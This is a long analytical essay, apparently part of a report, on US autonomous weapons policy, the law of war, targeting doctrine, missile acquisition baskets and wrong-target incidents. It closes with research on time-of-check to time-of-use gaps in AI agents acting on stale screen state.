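Mark Gubrud, a physicist and longtime critic of autonomous weapons, argued in *Semi-autonomous and on their own* (2015), an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that the Pentagon's "semi-autonomous" category covers missiles that in practice choose their own targets. An operator may have a certain ship in mind, but once the missile is on its own, its software has to work out which of the ships it detects is the right one. Gubrud considers this target selection, even if it is called something else.

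Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the 2012 directive, and the political scientist Michael Horowitz defended the categories in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015). They classify a weapon by whether a person has decided to engage specific targets. Militaries have used homing munitions since the Second World War, and in a typical shot the weapon carries out a person's decision to attack a target already known to be there. Harpy is different because it may attack a radar that nobody has located. A definition that ignored this difference would put a homing torpedo fired at one ship in the same class as Harpy. Horowitz later ran the Pentagon office that receives requests for senior review, so both men have worked on the policy they defended.

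The disagreement is easier to settle for some shots than for others. If a missile is fired at a frigate that is alone in the basket, its recognition software has no real choice to make, and Scharre and Horowitz's description is accurate. If four merchant ships are also in the basket, a person still chose the frigate, but the software determines which ship the missile hits by comparing five shapes. Gubrud's description then fits better, even if the missile hits the frigate.

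The clause on LOAL munitions only partly addresses Gubrud's objection. It requires procedures that make the seeker less likely to find anything besides the intended targets in its acquisition basket, but it sets no minimum probability, and militaries rarely publish the procedures. A missile that qualifies as semi-autonomous also avoids review by the senior officials who might have questioned whether the procedures were good enough.

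In *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2023), Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic made the broader objection that the directive was no substitute for binding international law. They favor a treaty requiring meaningful human control over the use of force. The Pentagon replies that no single level of control suits every weapon and setting. That is a reasonable defense of a flexible standard, but it doesn't address the worry that the department can rewrite or waive its own policy.

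### The tanks that scatter

In an example from Noah Tan's article for Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation, which scatters before the swarm arrives. The formation seems to meet the definition of a specific target group at launch. But Tan thinks that letting the swarm then hunt for individual tanks would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original selection, and that it is unclear how far a commander would be responsible if the swarm violated the law of war.

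Suppose the formation had six tanks, and four tanks from another enemy unit are now in the same area. If the drones can't tell them apart and are equally likely to attack any of the ten, each attack has a 60 percent chance of being on a tank from the formation. The law of war may permit attacks on the other four, but nobody selected them. The directive's limits therefore depend on more than whether an attack is lawful.

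The rule on time and area offers a partial answer that Tan doesn't discuss. If the swarm can no longer complete the attack consistently with the commander's intentions, it must end the engagement or contact the operator. But applying this rule requires knowing what the commander intended. A commander who wanted to destroy that formation may regard the attack as over once the drones can't recognize its members. One who mainly wanted to clear the area of tanks may accept the attack continuing, although that order would have specified a type of target from the start. The brigade could avoid the problem by deciding before launch what the drones should do if the group breaks up.

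### When software proposes the targets

Software that draws up a list of targets can do much of the target selection outside the missile. Just Security notes that AI already automated or advised on parts of the targeting process in the Iran war. It also notes that individual weapons may become parts of a larger network, which could make definitions that focus on the weapon itself harder to apply. In what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare," AI agents would propose courses of action to commanders and carry out multi-step tasks. Tan finds it unclear where such uses fit in the directive.

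The directive excludes systems that aren't weapon systems, which encourages examining only the missile even when other software has produced the list of targets. That is odd if target selection is what matters. Treating the targeting software as part of the weapon might change little, though. If an officer approves each target on the list, that formally counts as selection by the operator, and the whole arrangement could still be semi-autonomous and skip senior review. The classification would change only if the Pentagon also decided that some approvals were too cursory to count as selection.

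### A revision under orders

The directive's terms became part of a public dispute in February 2026, when the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, disagreed over a contract. One issue was whether the military could use Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

"Fully autonomous" isn't a term in the directive. A contract that ruled out fully autonomous weapons might cover only unsupervised weapons, or operator-supervised ones as well. If it used the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, it would still allow Claude to help guide a LOAL missile whose crew had selected the target and followed good procedures. It might also allow Claude to suggest targets for people to approve. Tan warns that such loose language can keep companies and citizens from understanding the positions they take.

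On June 5, 2026, President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which ordered the defense secretary to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the purposes included accounting for rapidly evolving AI capabilities and ensuring that AI systems respect the chain of command.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week later, concerned that a fast revision would weaken testing and human judgment. He quoted the memorandum's aim of eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment." Much of his letter is about harm to the United States. He warned that hastily fielded weapons could kill American or allied troops. He added that an adversary might manipulate the weapons into doing so, hoping that a host country would then close its bases or airspace to US forces. He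 also asked about AI systems that recommend targets, which the directive may not cover.

The 90 days ended on September 3. No revised directive appears to have been published by early December 2026, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has moved ahead with a new command that will promote these weapons. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command is planned to reach initial operating capability by October 1, 2027.

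Congress may write some of the rules itself. Basumallik and colleagues explain that the House's draft of the 2027 NDAA would give the Pentagon a year after enactment to update its policy, and would require procedures to identify the people responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending each use of force. The Senate committee's version is much more detailed. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it would write the existing review process into law, require ways for operators to intervene, and create a repository of failures and near misses. It would also prohibit autonomous systems and AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. But it doesn't directly address the directive's waiver, so it is unclear whether the waiver would survive.

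One Senate provision closely related to Gubrud's complaint would require systems to keep records of their target selection data and logic. If the final rule covered LOAL missiles, investigators could learn how many objects a seeker had found in its basket and why it locked onto one of them. However, the missile would have to transmit the record before it destroyed itself on impact.

Neither version appears to have become law by early December. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's bill in July over the war in Iran, and that the House passed its own 216 to 212 on July 22. Democrats were still trying to remove a measure on technology cooperation with Israel on November 12, according to *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026).

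The U.S. Senate's *HALO Act* (2026), a bill from Senator Adam Schiff, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage targets" without further human intervention or communication. The directive's definition uses "select and engage" instead. With "or," a weapon might qualify just because it completes an attack on its own. Unless another provision excluded it, even a Javelin could count as autonomous after launch, although its gunner chose the tank before firing.

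## What the law of war and targeting doctrine require

The Pentagon can rewrite or waive Directive 3000.09, but the law of war would still bind it. No general treaty rule in that law depends on when a weapon locks onto its target. The closest rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions that restricts how armed forces conduct attacks. The United States signed the protocol and never ratified it, but many of its rules on attacks are also customary law, which binds states that haven't joined the treaty.

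The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organization that has long helped develop the law of war, applies these rules to autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Its reading is influential but doesn't bind states. The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon much as the directive does, except that it counts mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons and the directive excludes them. Autonomy in "locking on" to pre-defined targets isn't enough to meet the ICRC's definition, so a missile fired at one reported tank doesn't become an autonomous weapon just because it locks on after launch.

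### Attacks must have a specific military objective

Article 51(4) of the protocol prohibits indiscriminate attacks, which it defines as:

- attacks without a specific military objective
- attacks using a weapon or method that nobody can direct at a specific military objective
- attacks using a weapon or method whose effects the attacker can't limit as the law requires

The ICRC accepts that the user of an autonomous weapon won't know which object will trigger a strike, so it doesn't read the word "specific" as requiring the attacker to choose an individual object, as a Javelin gunner does. Under that stricter reading, a crew that sent Brimstone missiles to search an area for tanks would break the law every time. In the ICRC's view, the user must instead make sure that every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active.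 An order to hit any tank in the valley can pass this test if only lawful targets could trigger the weapon.

Using Richard Moyes's heat-seeking weapon in a valley with four tanks and 12 civilian trucks would violate the rule against indiscriminate attacks. The ICRC would call the attack indiscriminate if the user could reasonably expect the trucks to trigger the weapon, presumably even if it happened to hit a tank. A user who doesn't know what else could trigger the weapon also violates the rule, because the ICRC considers that equivalent to firing blind.

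The law and the directive apply to different things in the acquisition basket. If a crew fires a LOAL missile at one reported tank and three other enemy tanks are in the basket, the directive's clause on LOAL munitions matters because no operator selected those three, yet hitting any of the four could be lawful. If the three extra vehicles are instead civilian trucks that the seeker might mistake for tanks, the crew may still comply with the clause, which mentions only targets, but may well violate Article 51(4).

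Article 51(5) prohibits bombardment that treats several clearly separate military objectives in a town or village as one, so a commander can't declare the whole town to be the objective.

Under Article 52(2), an object's status as a military objective can change over time. An object qualifies only if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. A civilian truck that carries soldiers to the front may qualify on the way there but not on the way back. The attacker's judgment therefore has to remain correct until the weapon strikes. Locking on after launch often goes with a long gap between judgment and strike, but the operator of a laser-guided Hellfire can watch the target the whole time even when the missile locks on late.

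### Precautions and the duty to call off an attack

Article 57(2) applies to people who plan or decide on attacks. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm. They must not launch an attack they expect to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones.

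An attacker must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The treaty states this duty without qualification, while the customary rule, as the ICRC formulates it, requires the attacker to do "everything feasible." Neither is generally understood to ban weapons that can't be recalled after launch. A Javelin gunner can't call off the shot after pulling the trigger, so any checking has to happen before then.

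According to the ICRC, a commander can't escape the duty to cancel an attack by choosing a weapon that reports nothing back. Such a weapon would keep the commander from learning of a reason to cancel, but the choice of weapon is itself subject to the duty to take precautions. Using an autonomous weapon doesn't excuse an attacker from measures that would have been feasible with another weapon.

A similar argument can apply to ordinary missiles. Suppose a crew could attack a tank at the edge of a village with either a laser-guided Hellfire or the radar-guided, fire-and-forget version. The person aiming the laser can keep watching and may be able to steer the missile away if a bus pulls up. The rule on precautions may therefore require the crew to use the laser-guided missile if doing so is no more dangerous for them. If using the laser would expose them to air-defense missiles, they would have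 a better case for the radar-guided version.

Lawyers disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins. It could begin when the weapon finds a target, which for many weapons would be close to the moment of lock. The ICRC argues instead that it begins at activation, when the weapon stops needing a person. Suppose someone launches and activates a drone at noon, and it destroys one radar at 1:00 and another at 2:00. In the ICRC's view, these are two attacks that both began at noon, and the user had to judge the lawfulness of both before then. The ICRC's main reason is that the law requires people to make these judgments, and they can't be sure of another chance after activation. It also cites a 1996 protocol on mines, which applies several rules about attacks from the moment someone lays a mine.

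Judging every strike in advance is especially hard when the target's location is unknown. Attacking a radar beside a clinic offers a similar military advantage to attacking an identical radar in the desert, but it endangers far more civilians. A user who can't rule out the strike beside the clinic has to be satisfied that it would also be proportionate. Some states argue that the user should weigh the military advantage of the attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this when several drones hunt radars as part of one operation against an air-defense system. But unrelated strikes don't become a single attack just because the same drone carries them out.

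### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States isn't a party to the protocol, but it has conducted law-of-war reviews as a matter of policy since 1974 (Wood and Hamilton, *Winning by the Rules*, 2026). These reviews are separate from the directive's senior review.

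Reviewers examine a weapon's normal or expected uses. They can assess whether crews could use a LOAL missile lawfully, but they can't know what will be in its basket in a particular attack years later. The people who fire it have to judge that. A weapon can therefore pass its review and still be unlawful to fire in a particular place.

The ICRC argues that a state must repeat the review if a modification changes how a weapon selects or engages targets, including a change that comes from machine learning. Wood and Hamilton point out that militaries have good reasons to retrain their models on recent battlefield data, but that testing one version can take longer than building the next. They suggest placing legal and operational advisers inside defense companies so that review can happen during development. This could catch problems earlier, but it wouldn't settle how much a model must change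 before it needs another review. Wood and Hamilton note that even a small change in training can significantly alter a model's behavior.

If a weapon keeps learning after activation, no review beforehand can cover what it may learn. The ICRC considers such weapons likely to be indiscriminate by nature, which would make them unlawful everywhere.

### Two treaties that regulate weapons after release

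Hague Convention VIII of 1907 contains an early rule about what a weapon may do after it leaves its user. In the text published by the US State Department, Article 1 prohibits torpedoes "which do not become harmless when they have missed their mark." Torpedoes of the time could not seek another ship, but one that missed could still drift and explode against whatever it touched. The same article requires unanchored contact mines to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them.

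The torpedo rule concerns a single target and requires the torpedo to become harmless when the attack on that target fails. The rule is harder to apply to a modern homing torpedo that misses and turns around for another attempt, because it may still be pursuing the ship its crew selected. A torpedo that starts searching for any other ship conflicts much more clearly with the rule's purpose.

The United States ratified the 1907 *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* in 1909, and it entered into force the next year, according to the National Security Archive. But the convention applies only if every country fighting in a war has joined it. A historical study, *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, finds that it has not been strictly applicable in any war since 1907, though it has influenced customary law on sea mines.

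The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions prohibits weapons that scatter explosive submunitions over an area. It exempts a munition if it meets all these conditions:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than 4 kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic feature that deactivates it.

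BONUS, a European artillery shell, qualifies for the exemption. It releases two submunitions that scan the ground for armored vehicles as they fall, and each fires at one vehicle. The American CBU-97 bomb also uses sensors to find individual vehicles, but it carries 40 small warheads, too many to qualify. The United States, Russia and China haven't joined the convention.

Under the convention, a person doesn't have to choose the "single target object". A BONUS crew aims at an area, and the submunitions find the vehicles after release. The convention allows this, but limits how many objects one munition can hit and regulates what happens to submunitions that don't explode. The ICRC cites legal commentators who think the word "object" implies vehicles or equipment, not people.

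### The Red Cross's proposed limits

The ICRC wants a new treaty with similar limits for autonomous weapons. It would ban those that target people and those whose effects users can't adequately understand, predict and explain. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. The treaty would limit the area and duration of their use and how many targets they could engage, and would allow them only where no civilians or civilian objects were present. As far as feasible, people would have to be able to supervise them and switch them off in time. Otherwise, the weapons would need a way to destroy or neutralize themselves.

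These limits would reduce the number of possible strikes that a user has to judge in advance. The limit on target type does the most to keep those judgments from going out of date. The ICRC's August *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers. The bus may return to civilian use before the weapon strikes, whereas a tank is unlikely to become a civilian vehicle. The tank's crew might still surrender, so this limit makes mistakes less likely but doesn't rule them out.

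The proposed rule would take some useful options away from armies. For example, an autonomous weapon couldn't attack ordinary pickup trucks carrying enemy soldiers, even when the attack would otherwise be lawful. The ICRC considers this acceptable because the same weapon might strike fleeing civilians in similar trucks. It also notes that militaries already use autonomous weapons mostly against missiles, radars and warships.

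The ICRC doesn't propose specific numbers of hours, square kilometers or strikes. The directive's limits on time and area depend on what the commander intends. A treaty could limit the commander too, but states would have to agree on how strict to make the limits.

### The UN talks in 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties. The talks work by consensus, so one country can block a decision.

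In July 2026, the CCW's expert group had a draft report that could have served as a basis for treaty negotiations. According to the ICRC, the draft would have prohibited using autonomous weapons whose effects people couldn't anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also called for human judgment and control. But it didn't ban targeting people, and it no longer included an earlier rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC still urged states to adopt the draft and start negotiating, and proposed wording to restore that rule and add the ban.

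The experts met again at the end of August. On September 4, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that diplomats doubted the group would agree on any document. The group did adopt a report, but it was heavily weakened, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), an account sympathetic to a treaty.

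The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on November 21 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law was sufficient. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

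Much of the argument on the last night was about wording. Løvold writes that at around 2 a.m. the text proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions." Russia objected, and by 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to produce a text, and states will then decide whether to make it binding.

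The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. States will at least have a text to work on, but either Russia or the United States can still prevent it from becoming a binding CCW protocol. The ICRC's limits on targets, area and time are still only proposals.

### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

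Within the law, commanders use rules of engagement and standard procedures to decide who may fire at what. In the United States, many of these procedures come from joint publications, manuals that apply to all the armed services.

Joint Publication 3-60, *Joint Targeting*, distinguishes deliberate from dynamic targeting. In deliberate targeting, planners review the intelligence on known targets and check whether attacking each one would comply with the law and the rules of engagement. A commander then approves the list. A pilot may be assigned a particular bunker, with the weapon and aimpoint already chosen. The pilot still decides how to fly the attack and should hold fire if something is clearly wrong. The permission ends when the attack is complete or a commander cancels it.

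Some planned targets have a scheduled time of attack. Others are "on call," meaning that forces are ready to attack them but wait for a request. On-call targets show that the time of an attack can be left open even when the target is fixed. For example, forces might be ready to attack a particular bridge whether the request comes today or next week.

Dynamic targeting is for targets that planners found too late, didn't expect or have to reconsider. It has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Suppose a drone spots a missile launcher. Analysts locate and identify it while sensors keep following it. Staff then check the restrictions and the danger to civilians, and choose a weapon. The process may take minutes, but someone with the authority still approves an attack on that specific launcher. The commander decides in advance who can approve attacks and which kinds of target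 have priority.

If the sensors lose the launcher, the attackers usually have to fix its position again, and may have to find it again first. Approval to attack that launcher doesn't automatically cover the next one they see. A drone swarm that keeps hunting after a tank formation scatters may attack what it finds next without new approval.

### Three types of control for close air support

Close air support means air attacks on enemies near friendly troops. A joint terminal attack controller (JTAC), usually on the ground, directs the aircraft and gives permission to release weapons. Joint Publication 3-09.3, *Close Air Support*, describes three types of control.

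| | What the controller settles | What the aircrew decides | When permission ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Type 1** | The target and each attack, while seeing both the aircraft and the target | How to carry out the attack within the controller's instructions | After one attack, or when the controller aborts it |
| **Type 2** | The target and each attack, without having to see both the aircraft and the target | The same as in Type 1 | The same as in Type 1 |
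| **Type 3** | The targets or area, and restrictions on several attacks | When to attack and, if the restrictions allow, which target to hit next | When the engagement or its time window ends, or when the controller aborts |

Under Types 1 and 2, the controller says "cleared hot" for each attack. A controller using Type 2 may rely on a scout or a video feed without necessarily knowing less about the target, since a good camera can show more than a distant view through binoculars.

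Under Type 3, the controller says "cleared to engage," and the crew can make several attacks without asking again. For example, the controller might permit attacks on a column of trucks east of a river for 15 minutes, as long as the aircraft fly from north to south. The crew can choose which truck to attack first. If another column arrives, the permission doesn't cover it, because the controller specified a particular group. If the controller had said "any military vehicle east of the river," the permission might cover the new column. Type 3 permission can apply to a particular group or to anything that fits a description, depending on the restrictions.

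None of the three types depends on when a missile locks on. The controller clears the pilot to release the weapon, so a pilot may have a missile locked onto a tank without permission to fire. The controller can call an abort under all three types, but an abort call after release helps only if the weapon can still be diverted or disabled.

The publication also distinguishes two methods of attack. In "bomb on target," the crew must find the target or aimpoint before releasing a weapon. In "bomb on coordinate," the crew can release it at a specified location without seeing the target. Either method can be used with any type of control, so a controller can approve each attack separately even when the crew never sees the target.

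### Weapons hold, tight and free

Air-defense crews may have only seconds to act, so commanders often give permission to fire before any particular aircraft appears. Joint Publication 3-01, *Countering Air and Missile Threats*, describes three weapons control statuses. Under weapons hold, crews may fire only in self-defense or on a formal order. Under weapons tight, they may fire only at targets positively identified as hostile. Under weapons free, they may fire at anything not positively identified as friendly.

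The main difference between weapons tight and weapons free is that crews can shoot down an unidentified aircraft under weapons free, but can't under weapons tight unless another exception applies. The law of war still applies under weapons free, so a commander who declares it needs good reason to believe that no civilian aircraft will be in the area. The crew then chooses individual targets until the commander changes the status.

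US air-defense crews also have different orders for stopping an attack. "Cease engagement" stops further firing at a target but lets missiles already in flight continue. "Hold fire" is an emergency order to stop firing and, if possible, destroy missiles the crew has already launched.

Crews may fire in self-defense even under weapons hold, so correct identification matters under every weapons control status. In March 2003, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border, killing both airmen. The British inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radars. The Patriot crew believed the missile was coming toward them and fired in self-defense, as they were permitted to do against such a threat.

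### Kill boxes

The "kill box" that a Brimstone missile searches by itself differs from a kill box in US doctrine, which Joint Publication 3-09, *Joint Fire Support*, describes as a three-dimensional area that forces use to coordinate their attacks. In a blue kill box, aircraft can attack targets on the ground without further coordination with the headquarters that established it. A purple kill box also allows ground forces to fire artillery and other indirect weapons into it, with arrangements to keep aircraft out of the path of fire.

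The headquarters sets the box's boundaries and the times it is in effect, and can cancel it early. Crews may search inside it and choose what to attack, but they still have to identify targets and follow the rules of engagement. Being inside the box doesn't make a farmhouse a lawful target. The box removes the need for one kind of permission, the coordination that stops friendly forces from hitting one another.

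A human crew in a kill box can notice a red cross on a roof or decide that a truck looks civilian, but a missile searching the same area can apply only the checks in its software. Limiting the missile to the same boundaries as the crew therefore doesn't replace the crew's judgment.

### Positive identification and no-strike lists

"Positive identification" has at least two meanings. In air defense, it means identifying an object by observing it or analyzing its characteristics, such as radar signals. In rules of engagement, it has often meant reasonable certainty that a proposed target is a legitimate military target. Neither meaning necessarily requires knowing which individual object it is. A crew may be sure that a vehicle is an enemy tank without knowing whether it is the one a scout reported an hour earlier.

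A no-strike list names places, such as hospitals, that forces must not attack because the law or the rules of engagement protect them. Shooters can't override the list just because a building looks military. If a place loses its protection, it can come off the list, but only people with the authority to remove it can make that decision. A separate restricted target list covers lawful targets that forces may attack only under certain conditions, for instance that they don't destroy a nearby power line.

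A US air attack in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015 shows how these safeguards can fail together. An AC-130 gunship was supposed to support an operation against a building held by the Taliban. According to a US Central Command investigation released in 2016, the crew had taken off early without a full briefing or the no-strike list, and some of the aircraft's communications equipment failed. When the crew entered the building's coordinates, the targeting system pointed to an empty field. They then looked for a building that matched a description from Afghan forces and found a large compound nearby, which was a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières. The organization had given the hospital's location to the US military. The attack killed 42 people.

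The original order was for a particular building. When the coordinates failed, the crew searched for it using a description that also fit the hospital. They could have learned from the no-strike list that the hospital was protected, but they didn't have the list on board.

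## What can change between approval and effect

The crew that attacked the Kunduz hospital lacked information that other people already had. A crew can also start with accurate information that goes out of date before the weapon arrives. The same can happen to an AI agent that acts on an approval from minutes or days earlier.

### How an acquisition basket grows

Suppose a patrol aircraft reports an enemy ship's position, and a LOAL missile starts searching for the ship some time later. The ship may have gone in any direction, so the seeker has to search a circle around the reported position. If the ship moves at speed *v*, the report is *t* old when the search starts, and the position was wrong by up to *e*, then the circle's radius is:

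*R* = *vt* + *e*

This circle is the acquisition basket. Suppose other ships are scattered independently, with an average of *d* per square nautical mile. The average number in the basket is the density times the area, or *dπR*². The chance that there are none, using the standard Poisson formula for random scattering, is:

exp(−*dπR*²)

At 20 knots, a ship covers about 2.67 nautical miles in 8 minutes. Adding 1 nautical mile of error makes *R* about 3.67 nautical miles. If there is one other ship per 100 square nautical miles (*d* = 0.01), the chance that no other ship is in the basket is about 66 percent.

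If the missile receives a new position, with the same error, one minute before it starts searching, *R* falls to about 1.33 and the chance rises to about 95 percent. The update cuts the radius by nearly two thirds, which cuts the area by more than 85 percent.

A commander can also use the formula to work out when a position report expires. For at least a 90 percent chance that no other ship is in the basket, the radius can be at most about 1.83 nautical miles. The position error takes up 1 mile of that, and a 20-knot ship covers the rest in about two and a half minutes, after which the crew needs a newer report.

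*An analytical high value target acquisition model* (Becker, 1986) also treats the escorts around a valuable ship as randomly scattered. One of its examples has eight escorts within 12 nautical miles, or about 0.018 per square nautical mile. At that density, the chances in the example above would be 47 percent without the update and 91 percent with it.

The simple model ignores the clustering of ships in shipping lanes and formations, as well as decoys and the missile's own navigation errors. A ship that holds a steady course is also easier to predict than the formula assumes, so the basket can be smaller.

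Another ship in the basket won't necessarily draw the missile away, either. Becker's missile examines ships from near to far, so a ship beyond the target doesn't matter if the missile has already locked onto the target. The missile may also correctly reject some of the wrong ships. Rejecting half of them has the same effect as halving the density, and raises the chance of avoiding a wrong ship from 66 to 81 percent.

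An empty basket doesn't guarantee a hit either. The seeker can search only a limited area, and CIMSEC's *A System of Systems Analysis is Needed for Maritime Strike* points out that the missile must start searching before the target has time to leave that area.

The National Research Council's *Network-Centric Naval Forces* (2000) used a fuller model to calculate how often a weapon needs an updated report of its target's position. In its example, a target moves at 40 knots among objects spaced 3,000 feet apart that a sensor could mistake for it. A simple seeker that can't distinguish the target from these objects needs a report every 30 seconds to find the target 90 percent of the time. A seeker that rejects 80 percent of the wrong objects needs one only every 75 seconds. In a military convoy, the wrong objects may be just 150 feet apart, which calls for much more accurate position reports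 or much better recognition. A missile and procedures that are adequate when objects are far apart can therefore be dangerous when they are close together.

### Two missiles that hit the wrong ship

On December 12, 1988, a US Navy jet fired a Harpoon anti-ship missile at an old hulk during an exercise off Hawaii. The missile instead hit an Indian freighter, the *Jagvivek*, and killed a crewman, although it carried no explosives. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (1988), the jet fired from beyond visual range of both ships. The Navy said the freighter's path was close enough "for the missile to guide on it instead of the original target."

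The Navy had procedures for keeping other ships out of the basket, as is now expected for LOAL munitions under Directive 3000.09. It had announced the exercise four days earlier and broadcast warnings to ships. A spokesman said surveying the area before firing was also standard practice. But the freighter's captain said the missile range had given him a course to steer and had told him 40 minutes before the impact that he was clear. The Navy said it would investigate his account. Even if he was clear when he was told so, a freighter moving at 15 knots would have travelled 10 nautical miles by the time of the impact.

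In the other case, from the Falklands War, two Argentine jets attacked a British naval force with Exocet missiles on May 25, 1982. The pilots hoped to hit an aircraft carrier, according to the Royal Navy (2021), but the missiles locked onto the *Atlantic Conveyor*, a merchant ship, and twelve men died. The official British despatch in The Gazette lists its cargo as helicopters, stores and equipment, including materials for a forward airstrip. That cargo probably made the ship a lawful target, unlike the *Jagvivek*.

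British ships had fired chaff, a cloud of reflective material that can look like a ship on radar. A week later, a secret briefing for Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher credited the chaff with luring the missiles away from a frigate, HMS *Ambuscade*. A self-published reconstruction, *Atlantic Conveyor*, argues that the missiles then rejected the chaff as a target and searched again. The carrier *Hermes* was ahead of them, bow-on. The *Atlantic Conveyor* was turning and almost side-on, so it would have looked larger on radar.

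That explanation is plausible, but it relies on inferring what the seekers detected. If it is right, the decoy added a false target to the basket and also led the missiles to search a second area, with different ships in it, after the pilots had made their choice.

### What a lock doesn't prevent

A missile that locks on before launch usually follows the object its gunner chose, but people can move close to that object while the missile is in flight. During a 17-second Javelin flight, a person can walk about 24 meters, and a car at 50 kilometers per hour can travel about 240 meters. If the target is a tank, a bus could pull up beside it, or its crew could climb out to surrender, and the seeker would keep following the tank.

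Suppose civilians arrive beside the tank at random, once every five minutes on average, and stay there. The chance that nobody arrives during a 17-second flight is exp(−17/300), or about 94 percent. For an 8-minute flight, it is about 20 percent. If nobody can stop the missile after launch, this risk depends on the length of the flight, not on when the missile locks on. LOBL shots tend to carry less of this risk because their flights tend to be short.

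### Correcting or stopping a weapon in flight

A launcher can send new target positions to a missile in flight, which shrinks the basket. *Captive Seeker with Real-Time Analysis Capability*, an article from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, describes this link for the Standard Missile 2, which ships fire at aircraft and other missiles. But the link can fail. In 1993, the Canadian Navy asked the laboratory to help find out why some messages weren't getting through.

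A new position gives the missile the target's location but does not show whether a bus has stopped beside it. Someone has to watch for that and be able to steer the missile away, as with a laser-guided Hellfire. Newer Tomahawk cruise missiles can also receive a new target by satellite. Such control lets a crew carry out the legal duty to suspend an attack even after launch. But a Harpoon covers about 300 meters per second, so the crew may have only seconds to notice the problem and choose a safer place for the missile to come down.

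Some missiles also destroy themselves if they haven't hit anything within a set time. The Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, does this roughly 17 seconds after launch. A drone that searches for hours can have a time limit too, after which it must return or crash in a safe place. These limits reduce the danger from a weapon that has missed or found nothing. They wouldn't have saved the *Jagvivek* if the missile reached it within its normal flight time.

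### Time-of-check to time-of-use

Security engineers call this gap "time-of-check to time-of-use" when it occurs in software. A program checks something and then acts on the result, but what it checked has changed in between. In the classic case, a program checks whether a user may open a file with a certain name. Before the program opens it, an attacker makes the name lead to a different file.

AI agents make this gap longer because the model takes time to produce each action. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 on ten desktop tasks and measured the time between each screenshot and the resulting click. The average was 6.5 seconds, and the longest was 13.2 seconds.

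Research on the problem is recent, and a 2026 review, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, listed only two papers on it. One of them, *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025), collected 66 tasks involving banking, travel, messaging and office work, and judged that 56 had a possible gap because one tool call read something that a later call assumed hadn't changed. That figure counts opportunities for mistakes, not actual mistakes, since a calendar that an agent reads will often stay the same before the later call.

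The most effective remedy tested was to combine two tool calls into one, so that the model didn't have to process the first result before the second call. In the messaging tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. Finding the risky pairs was harder. An automatic detector caught only 25 percent of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions and 14 percent of those in the agent's plans. Together, the remedies reduced the share of runs with a vulnerability from 12 percent to 8 percent.

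The other study, *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tested ten web-browsing agents on 14 cases, including five on real websites. In some cases, the page's layout changed while the model was planning, so that an advertisement covered the button it meant to click. In others, the information changed. For example, an agent told to spend at most $600 on a ticket saw a price of $500, which rose to $700 before it clicked. The remaining cases involved things that expired, such as one-time passwords.

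All ten agents failed every case with changed information or an expiring step. Three passed all the layout cases because they selected a button by its identity in the page's code, while the other seven clicked a position on the screen.

Clicking on a position resembles sending a missile to a reported location, because the click lands on whatever is there when it arrives. Selecting the button by its identity is more like locking onto an object and following it. But as with a Javelin, following the right object isn't enough if something else has changed, since the agent can click the right button and still buy a ticket at the wrong price.

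### Checking again before acting
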